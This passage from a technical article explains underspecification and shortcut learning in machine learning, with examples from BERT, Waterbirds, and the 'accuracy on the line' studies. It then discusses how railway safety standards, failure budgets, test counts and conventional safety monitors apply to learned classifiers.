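| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
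| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Chance differences between test sentences cannot explain these ranges. The standard deviation on the swapped pairs was 17 percentage points, whereas sampling noise alone would give about one point, because HANS has 1,000 pairs of each type.

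*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the same size of BERT on a different task, recognising paraphrases. On ordinary test data, the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09%. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80% on the test set, but an estimated 0.21% on the whole distribution from which the test examples were drawn. Most of the apparent difference between seeds therefore came from the choice of test examples.

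According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), McCoy's 100 versions fall into two groups. One group uses syntax, while the other treats a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. The groups lie in separate basins of the training loss, with a region of higher loss between them. The loss is about equally low in both basins, so it gives no reason to prefer the models that use syntax.

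### Underspecification

Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and their co-authors called this condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In the journal version (2022), they define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and call it underspecified if it could produce many different predictors that all do equally well on test data. Because the definition includes validation, a developer may make a pipeline less underspecified by adding a test to it, without changing the network.

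In one experiment, researchers trained 50 networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. Their average accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers pixelated the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 networks would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images but only about half a point apart on ordinary ones. Other corruptions, such as changes in brightness, widened the spread less.

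The same pattern appeared in medicine. Networks that graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes scored similarly on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. For classifiers of skin conditions, the variation between random seeds depended on the patient's skin type.

The health-record models predicted acute kidney injury. Hospital records contain medical measurements, but they also show when staff ordered tests and which tests they ordered together. These ordering habits can help predict illness in one hospital but differ in the next. D'Amour and colleagues changed the recorded times and the mix of laboratory tests while keeping the relevant medical measurements the same. Some of the models' decisions flipped, and the number of flips depended on the random seed.

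### Underspecification and mismatch

A model can also fail because the rule that is most accurate on its training data is the wrong one after deployment. In the earlier example of Fisher's discriminant with a faint but reliable feature, ignoring that feature raised the error rate to about 2.3%. If the feature stopped predicting the class after deployment, every model that had maximised training accuracy would fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural mismatch between training and use, and distinguish it from underspecification.

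An underspecified pipeline can produce models that behave well on the changed inputs without losing any ordinary accuracy. Some of the 100 BERT versions classified two thirds of the swapped sentences correctly and others classified none correctly, although their MNLI scores were within 1.2 points of each other. A developer who trains for higher MNLI accuracy has no particular reason to expect a model that does well on the swapped sentences. Fixing a mismatch takes different training data or a different objective, while fixing underspecification takes an extra requirement that selects among the models the pipeline can already produce.

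Varying the seed can reveal underspecification, but similar behaviour across seeds does not rule it out. All 100 versions failed on the passive sentences, yet a model that handled passives correctly might score just as well on MNLI. The usual training procedure may never produce such a model. The simplicity bias of neural networks can have this effect, as in the experiment where networks kept relying on handwritten digits and did not use the equally informative photographs.

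### Landbirds, waterbirds and their backgrounds

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but relies on a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and co-authors built Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The classifier must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background usually give the same label.

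| Training images | Number | Rule based on the bird | Rule based on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | right | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | right | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right | right |

The background rule is right about 95% of these images without using the bird. The two rules give different answers only on the 240 mismatched images. In a test set of 1,000 images with the same mix, about 50 would be mismatched, and only about 12 would show a waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report a model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, called worst-group accuracy, which is 0% for the background rule.

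A large network can reach perfect training accuracy without learning the bird rule, by using the background for most images and memorising the 240 mismatched ones. The bird rule and the background rule with memorised exceptions both separate the training images, but they give different labels to a new photograph of a duck on a lawn.

A stronger correlation can raise a model's test score while making the model less reliable. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment in which colour predicted whether a vehicle was a bus or a truck. When the strength of this correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.9, the score for trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same correlation and fell by 21% on test images without it.

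### Accuracy on the line

For many changes of input, a model's ordinary test accuracy is a good predictor of its accuracy on the changed inputs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on changed inputs against its accuracy on ordinary ones, stretching both axes so that accuracies near 100% were further apart. On many of the plots, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line.

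The table gives R² for several of these plots. R² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit on the other score accounts for.

| Training data | Changed inputs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
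| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

The line usually lies below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy on the changed inputs, but by a predictable amount. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models only along the line.

Miller and colleagues explain how such a line can arise with a simple model. Suppose two equally common classes have means μ and −μ and normal noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weight vector w has length 1 then has accuracy Φ(w·μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Now let the change multiply μ by α and σ by γ, and add β times a random vector Δ of length 1 to μ. Substituting the new mean and noise gives

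Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(w·Δ)/(γσ)

In d dimensions, w·Δ is typically about 1/√d, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The last term is therefore close to zero when d is large, and all linear classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 81.5% on the changed inputs, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%.

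The formula also explains why equally accurate classifiers could disagree completely in the camera example. The new camera changes one pixel, and the classifiers differ in the weight they give it. Δ therefore lies along that pixel's direction rather than a random one, so w·Δ can be large for one classifier and zero for another.

A high R² is also compatible with underspecification because the models it covers range from poor to excellent, and most of the variation comes from that range. With an R² of 0.984, the scatter around the line is about 13% of the total spread. For models with the same ordinary accuracy, such as the 100 versions of BERT, the line predicts the same score on changed inputs, so it cannot show which is better.

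### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own result, most clearly in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a classifier must detect breast cancer. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the changed inputs come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on ordinary test images scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model's score over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but strong artificial changes to the training images reduced it considerably.

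R² was also low, at 0.44, when the team added independent noise of the same strength to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs. Independent noise adds variation in directions where ordinary photographs barely vary, and equally accurate boundaries may tilt towards those directions by different amounts.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report several data sets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on changed inputs. On such data sets, a developer who keeps the model with the best ordinary score discards the models that handle changed inputs best. Researchers who select models the same way cannot discover this pattern.

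In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that mislabelled training examples, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can make accuracy on changed inputs fall as ordinary accuracy rises. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. With correct labels, the two accuracies rose together, so the regional shortcut alone did not reverse the relationship. After the team corrupted many labels, the relationship became negative among networks that fitted all the training data. It remained positive, though weaker, among networks that stopped short of a perfect fit.

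Their theorem for linear classifiers shows how irrelevant features can cause errors on changed inputs. Suppose a classifier gives a + input a score of 3 and puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 400 irrelevant features. If each of these features shifts by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 400 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 4, to −1, and the label flips. With only 100 such features, the score falls by 1, to 2, and the label stays the same.

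A classifier acquires such weights when it memorises mislabelled examples, because the relevant features indicate the correct label and it must use other features to output the wrong one. More data can make this worse. If 10% of labels are wrong, enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples increases the number of errors to memorise from 100 to 1,000. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets with noisy labels raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on changed inputs.

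Developers can sometimes check whether accuracy on ordinary inputs predicts accuracy on changed inputs, even without labels for the changed inputs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when networks' accuracies on the two kinds of input follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree follow a similar one. A developer can therefore estimate the line from agreement and use it to predict a network's accuracy on the changed inputs. If agreement doesn't follow a line, ordinary accuracy is probably a poor guide to accuracy on the changed inputs.

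### Newer models

Recent models show the same kinds of failure. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studied language models adapted to transcribe speech, using 460 hours of recordings in the main comparison. The variation in word error rate between seeds, as a share of the average, was 1.1% on easy recordings from the training source, 4.7% on hard ones, and 18.6% on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings by volunteers. Most of the increase comes from the change of source, and some comes from the difficulty of the recordings.

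The seed with the lowest error rate on the training source had the highest error rate on Common Voice, although none of the seeds had trained badly. With few seeds, this reversal alone is weak evidence. With five seeds, for example, it would happen by chance one time in five if the two rankings were unrelated.

The study also measured gaps in error rates between groups of speakers. The gap between accents varied greatly with the seed, but only 4% of this variation remained after adjusting for overall accuracy. A seed that gives worse results for everyone can therefore seem biased against a particular accent. The gap between genders, by contrast, had almost no correlation with overall accuracy.

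Models trained on very large collections of images and text still used shortcuts in 2025. On the questions in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which target misleading correlations in images, the best vision-language model scored 37.9%. The questions are meant to be difficult for such models, so the score does not estimate how often they fail in ordinary use.

### Stress tests and lucky seeds

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test score does not measure. A developer can score the model separately on each subgroup, as with the skin types, or test it on changed inputs, as with the pixelated photographs. A developer can also change one aspect of an input that should not matter, as with the times in the hospital records, and see whether the output changes.

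Removing information can also expose a shortcut. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) took models that judge answers to questions about images and tested them without the images. The models had learned text-only shortcuts that worked on ordinary test data and failed elsewhere. Training designed to counter these shortcuts raised average accuracy on six kinds of changed input from 68.1% to 78.5%.

If seeds differ on a stress test, a developer might train many models and keep the best. This works only if the advantage carries over to other inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested this for certified guarantees against small changes to the input. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was weak, so the best seed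 on one test set might be only average on another.

If changing the seed can produce a significant difference between two runs of one method, a significant difference between single runs of two methods may not mean that either method is better. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that researchers who allow for this variation need more evidence to claim that one model outperforms another.

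A stress test covers only the changes somebody has thought of. If McCoy and colleagues had tested only passive sentences, they would have seen all 100 versions fail almost identically and missed the large differences between them.

### Ensembles

As with the medical classifiers, a vote among many models cannot correct an error that all of them share. On the 9,815 ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 versions of BERT were wrong about the same 526, roughly a third of the errors a single version makes. Some of those examples probably have incorrect labels, and others require counting or knowledge of the world.

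On changed inputs, a majority vote can do much worse than the best single version. The versions got 19% of the swapped sentences right on average, while the best got about 66% right. A majority vote is right about a sentence only if at least half of the versions are, so its accuracy could be at most twice the average, or about 39%.

Disagreement among the members can be a reason to refer a case to a person, but it gives no warning if they have all learned the same shortcut.

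### Training models to disagree

Some researchers therefore train the members to be different. Damien Teney and co-authors proposed training a set of models that all fit the data, with a penalty when two models respond to the same changes in the input. They measure a model's response by the gradient of its score. For a linear classifier this gradient is the weight vector w, so the penalty pushes the models' weight vectors towards right angles to each other.

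In the earlier example, the training points are (2, 1), labelled +, and (−2, −1), labelled −. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate these points, but they are perpendicular, so they disagree on half of all input directions. For example, (1, 0) labels the input (1, −1.5) as +, while (0, 1) labels it as −. A developer who finds out the true label of this input can discard one of the two. If the label is +, the weights (1, 0) remain, but (2, 1) also fits all three points, and the developer would need further examples to choose between them.

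Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn turned this into a two-step procedure in 2022. The developer first trains several versions of a model to fit the labelled training data but give different predictions on unlabelled inputs from the new source. The developer then labels a few of the inputs on which the predictions differ and keeps the version that classifies them best. For Waterbirds, one version would ideally use the bird and another the background, and a few labelled images of ducks on lawns would be enough to choose between them.

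The unlabelled inputs matter because models can disagree in so many ways. A photograph of 10,000 pixels allows 10,000 mutually perpendicular weight vectors, most of which correspond to nothing useful. Two models could treat the bird identically and differ only in the weight they give the covered pixel. A varied set of models may also fail to include a good one. Work on keeping several candidate rules continues, for example in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026).

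### Data that break the correlation

The most direct remedy is to train on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If Waterbirds had as many mismatched images as matched ones, the background rule would be right only half the time. Developers can also give the rare images more weight. Counting each waterbird on land about 62 times would give that group the same total weight as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

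Putting extra weight on some examples may have little effect on a network that fits every training image, because the patched background rule makes no errors on any of them, however they are weighted. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, multiplying an example's loss by 62 is nearly the same as lowering its score by log 62, or about 4.1. On separable data the scores grow without limit, so this difference eventually becomes negligible. Sagawa and co-authors found a similar problem in deep networks. Minimising the loss of the worst group helped on new images only when they also used a stronger penalty on the network's weights or stopped training early.

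Adding new images to the training set makes it harder for a model to keep relying on a shortcut than reweighting the existing images does. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a way to make such images automatically. One program finds the bird in a training image, another traces its outline, and an image generator fills in four different backgrounds. The label stays the same, so the background no longer predicts it as well. The generator could introduce new shortcuts, such as a faint edge around the bird, so it matters that the validation and test images remain unaltered.

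Another approach prepares the classifier for a range of possible changes. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses labelled data from several sources and very few unlabelled images from a new one, and trains the classifier for the worst case among the distributions the new source might plausibly have. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on the new source by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and 6.6% on coloured handwritten digits. Some of the older adaptation methods tested did worse than ordinary training, because making the sources look alike can match the backgrounds of the images instead of the birds.

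Many of these methods require someone to know in advance which correlation to break, a requirement that *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes as typical of earlier remedies. The designers of Waterbirds chose the backgrounds themselves, so they could label them, vary them and count the exceptions. A hospital that buys a classifier for tissue images may not know whether the stain, the scanner or something else plays the role that the background plays in Waterbirds.

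## Safety assessment of learned classifiers, 2020–2026

When a machine's failure could injure people, its maker usually has to convince an independent assessor that dangerous failures will be rare enough. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, considered how an assessor could judge a classifier when the training data do not determine its decision boundary.

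### From classification to a failure budget

The basic standard for such machines is IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as stopping a train before a red signal. Each safety function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), depending on how serious a failure would be. A higher level allows fewer dangerous failures. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that on the Copenhagen metro, for example, door control is SIL 3 and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4.

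Braband and Schäbe point out that the SIL does not depend on what is inside the control system. If a neural network replaces a conventional program in a SIL 4 function, the function is still SIL 4.

Safety assessors assign failure probabilities to hardware but not normally to software. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, but a software fault is systematic, meaning that it causes a failure whenever the same conditions occur. For software, assessors instead check that the developers used methods that leave few faults.

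Braband and Schäbe argue that this doesn't work for machine learning. Many boundaries fit in the gap between the classes, and the chosen one depends on a random sample of examples, so its decisions have some probability of being wrong. They conclude that an assessor should treat the classifier as a statistical model and allot it part of the function's budget for random dangerous failures.

This conclusion is reasonable, but it does not follow from the gap alone. After training, the boundary is normally fixed, and the classifier gives the same output for the same input, like any other program. Its failure probability is the chance of meeting an input it misclassifies. The gap matters because boundaries with very different failure probabilities can fit the same training data, so the assessor needs other evidence about the boundary that training produced.

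The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe read this entry narrowly because it concerns AI that corrects faults in a running control system, which would make the system unpredictable. They argue that a classifier designed into the system from the start is a feature, and could be acceptable if its behaviour is statistically predictable. On this reading, the entry does not rule out such a classifier, but the assessor still needs a way to approve it.

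### An example with one measurement

Braband and Schäbe demonstrate their approach on a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. They assume that the measurements in each class follow a normal distribution. The system answers "left" up to a threshold z and "right" above it. If the dangerous error is to call a left object "right", its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

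where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left objects, and Φ is the normal probability function defined earlier.

Nobody knows m and σ exactly, so Braband and Schäbe replace both with pessimistic estimates. Each has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough, and they add 2γ to α to allow for this. (They note that this needs a Bayesian reading of γ, with a suitable prior.) A SIL 1 function may fail on at most 0.1 of the occasions when it is needed. They reserve half of this for hardware and half for the classifier, so

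0.05 = α + 2γ

and they suggest α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

They leave the rest of the calculation to the reader. Suppose the developers measure 100 left objects and find a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The pessimistic estimates of the mean and standard deviation are then about 0.23 and 1.19, which put the threshold at about 2.56. Without the allowance for uncertainty, it would be 1.96. The higher threshold also makes the system misclassify more right objects. If these have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the share wrongly called "left" rises from 2.1% to 7.4%.

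The same 100 objects also seem to be enough for SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, but only because the calculation assumes that the curve stays normal far beyond the data. Dividing the limit in the same proportions gives α = 0.000025 and a threshold of about 6.1, and 100 normally distributed measurements would almost never include one that high. Suppose the true distribution has heavier tails, such as Student's t with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation. About 2.6 left objects in 10,000 would then be above 6.1, ten times the intended α. A sample of 100 may be too small to tell the two curves apart.

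Braband and Schäbe recognise this problem and call their example academic because it assumes we know the true model. They also show four data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The standard summary statistics of all four agree to at least two decimal places, but their plots look very different, and a straight line is a sensible model for only one of them.

### Perfect training accuracy

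For real classifiers, Braband and Schäbe require either 100% correct classification of the training data or a well-calculated error probability. They reason that a misclassified training example may represent a region of similar inputs that the classifier also gets wrong.

Training errors are worth investigating, but their absence provides little assurance, because large networks can fit random labels and a linear classifier with 100 features can fit almost any two-class labelling of 150 scans. Fitting mislabelled examples perfectly can also increase errors on altered inputs.

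Braband and Schäbe also cite George Cybenko's 1989 theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. They suggest adding units until the result converges. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Adding units also increases the number of boundaries that fit the same examples.

An assessor therefore has to rely on the second option, a well-calculated error probability. Without a trustworthy model of the data, the most direct way to estimate this probability is to test the finished classifier on new examples.

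### How many tests are enough

Suppose a classifier fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it passes all N trials is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. If the classifier passes all N trials, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. The same calculation works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate.

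| Level | Limit per demand | Failure-free trials | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ (34,000 years) |

The limits per demand apply to functions that are rarely needed, and the limits per hour apply to functions in frequent or constant use. If half of a limit is allotted to hardware failures, the classifier needs twice as many trials or hours. Braband and Schäbe give the same figure as the table for SIL 4, 3 × 10⁸ hours, but their figure for SIL 1, 3 × 10⁶ hours, is ten times the table's. That many hours would support a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 range.

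A fleet of 1,000 trains would need 34 years to reach the SIL 4 figure, provided that no dangerous failures occurred and the classifier did not change. Braband and Schäbe conclude that operating experience is too hard to accumulate, so assessors have to analyse the model itself.

The 30,000 trials for SIL 4 must be independent and resemble real use. A camera that takes 25 images per second records 30,000 images in 20 minutes. If these images all show the same stretch of track in the same weather, they provide far less evidence than 30,000 separate journeys. A developer who wants to allow for one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same limit.

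Choosing a classifier by its test result can also invalidate the calculation. Suppose a developer trains 50 networks from different seeds, and each has a true failure probability of 0.001. Each network has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If their results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. The developer could present that network's result as evidence for a limit of 0.001, although the network is no better than the other 49. Testing the chosen network on a fresh set of trials avoids this problem.

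### When the results stop applying

Railway companies usually update safety software only every few months or years because each new assessment takes so long. In the Siemens paper *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) expect learned components to change much more often. Developers may retrain a component because it made a mistake, its surroundings changed, or the law requires new tests. They propose automating much of the testing and running each new version on real trains before letting it control them.

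Retraining produces a new boundary, but the earlier trials tested the old one. Part of the evidence from those trials can carry over if the two classifiers almost always agree. The new classifier's failure probability is at most that of the old one plus the share of inputs on which they disagree. A developer can measure disagreement on new inputs without labeling them. If the old classifier passed 30,000 trials and the new one agrees with it on another 30,000 inputs, the new failure probability is below 0.0002 with at least 90% confidence.

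In practice, retrained networks may disagree too often for this to help. In experiments by Lockfisch and colleagues, blood-cell classifiers that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on about 0.4% of images, 40 times the SIL 4 limit.

A classifier can also fail because conditions in use differ from those in the tests. Suppose it never fails in ordinary conditions, but fails half the time in a kind of fog that was absent from the tests. If one demand in 1,000 occurs in this fog, the overall failure probability is 0.0005, five times the SIL 4 limit. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, describes models trained on images from particular MRI scanners that lost accuracy on images from other machines. It also describes a learned drone-racing controller that beat the Swiss champion but lost easily to human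 champions after a small change to the track.

Even representative trials can miss a rare situation. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 demands, there is a 74% chance that 30,000 trials will not include it. A classifier that always fails in this situation may still meet the SIL 4 limit on average, even though it protects no one in that situation. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) warns that purely statistical measures can overlook such cases, and proposes a method for identifying hazards before the system is built.

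Engineers can also restrict a system to the conditions for which they have evidence, called its operational design domain. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a system that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and the shift of the part within it (5 millimetres). A program can easily check such limits, but, like stress tests, they cover only the kinds of change that people considered when designing them.

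### Labelled points in the plane

Braband and Schäbe end with an open challenge. An engineer receives a set of points in the plane, each labelled as one of two classes. Nobody knows what process produced the points, but the engineer has some control over how many there are. The decision is safety-related, with a given safety integrity level (SIL). They ask under which assumptions the engineer can make a safety argument, and how to check those assumptions in practice. They hope that a solution might extend to higher dimensions.

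The challenge has no solution without assumptions, because any point outside the set could belong to either class. One useful assumption is that the points are drawn independently from the same source as future inputs. The engineer can then keep 30,000 points out of training and test the finished classifier on them. If it makes no errors, its failure probability is below 0.0001 with 95% confidence, regardless of the algorithm or the number of dimensions.

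If the engineer uses all the points for training, the earlier bound, which holds for every separator, can replace the test, but it requires many more points. For a straight line in the plane that separates all the training points, the bound requires about 500 points to support the SIL 1 limit with the same confidence, compared with 30 for a separate test. For SIL 4, it requires about 940,000. The bound also limits only the average error rate over the source.

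A different assumption gives a guarantee for every input. Suppose all inputs lie in a square with sides of length 1, and points of opposite classes are always at least 0.05 apart. A 29 by 29 grid divides the square into 841 cells, and no two points in the same cell are more than 0.049 apart. If each cell contains one labelled point, every input's nearest labelled point is at most 0.049 away and must have the same class, so the nearest-neighbour rule never makes an error.

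This argument does not extend well to higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, a similar grid needs 64 cells per side, or about 10¹⁸ labelled points. Even the best arrangement would need at least 4 trillion points, because each one covers so little of the space.

The assumption of a gap is also hard to check. No finite sample can prove it, although finding two points of opposite classes less than 0.05 apart would disprove it. Support for the assumption has to come from knowledge of the process that produces the data, such as a physical law that prevents intermediate values. Braband and Schäbe reach a similar conclusion, and ask for a model of that process that engineers can justify in practice.

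Bounds on the classifier itself are easier to obtain. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend networks that, like Parseval networks, can provide a certified distance between each input and the decision boundary. If this distance is too small, the system can switch to a slower method or ask a person.

Such a certificate can also hold for a wrong label. To prove that labels are correct, the engineer still needs an assumption about the true classes, such as the gap of 0.05.

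### Standards and law since 2020

Several organisations have published guidance for learned systems, most of it about the evidence developers should collect. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. Zeller and colleagues note that it lists the topics to address but doesn't recommend methods. They also describe a 2021 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which sets out steps for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles.

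The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One product can contain components from different classes. The code library that carries out a network's arithmetic may be class I, while the trained network that runs on it is more likely class II or III.

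The report also distinguishes uses of AI by how much a safety function depends on them. They range from AI that makes decisions within the function to AI that designers have separated so well that it can't affect the function. In the latter case, existing safety standards apply whatever the AI's class. The report's example scheme allows the AI to keep learning during operation only when it is separated in this way.

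A third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes. Voting on its first part closes on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). According to a draft that BSI, the British standards body, published under the same title, the first part applies to class I software and, together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. The draft mentions class III only in connection with the hardware that runs such software. The specification is unfinished, and its part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

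European railways are moving even more cautiously. An April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, adds guidance on AI but leaves the existing recommendations unchanged (iTeh Standards, *Railway Applications*). According to the draft, engineers normally break a system's requirements down into software components and verify each one. A trained network has no such breakdown, and its training data probably don't represent every possible input, so it is hard to show how much of its behaviour the tests cover.

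Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use. They may use backup plans to achieve robustness, and must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article sets no numerical limits, so declaring 97% accuracy does not show that 97% is enough.

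These duties do not apply yet. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway uses to count as high-risk. For trains, however, the Act as adopted in 2024 works mainly through railway law, because legislators must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when they write future railway rules.

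The 2025 report of the National Academies compares 97.0% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs with a common target for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹. It concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap on their own. The gap is real, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy is measured per image, safety targets are often set per hour, and one misclassified image need not cause a dangerous action. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper on EfficientNet and counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The network's first guess was right about 84% of the time.

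Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the railway industry was using AI only for functions that are not safety-critical, such as predicting when track equipment needs maintenance. They proposed better certificates, explanations and operating limits, but did not claim that these are already enough for a SIL 4 safety case.

### A simple system that blocks dangerous outputs

Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to avoid an extensive assessment of the AI. One is to use it only where its errors can't hurt anyone. The other is to add a separate, conventional system with the required safety integrity level (SIL), which checks every potentially dangerous decision by a simpler method and blocks it if necessary. For example, if a network chooses a train's speed to save energy, a certified controller can compare the actual speed with the limit for that section of track and brake if the train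 goes too fast. The train then stays within the limit as long as the controller works, whatever boundary the network learned.

The conventional controller must ensure safety on its own, which may mean meeting a stricter requirement than its designers expect. The SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand applies to functions needed no more than about once a year. If the network produces dangerous outputs every few minutes, the controller must instead meet the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Frequent interventions also delay trains, which may tempt the operator to make the controller less strict.

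Two imperfect systems can also check each other, but their failure probabilities multiply only if they fail independently. Suppose a camera classifier and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their failures are independent, 0.01% of obstacles go undetected by both. But suppose 0.5% of obstacles appear in heavy rain, when each system misses half of them. Even if the systems fail independently during the rain, at least 0.125% of all obstacles go undetected by both, more than ten times as many.

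*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, also wants designers to include guardrails that detect a probable mistake and switch to a more reliable backup.

In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies report, the car's software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed braking. A backup that braked for any large object ahead would not have needed to choose among these classes. The car's manufacturer had installed automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it while the test software was driving.

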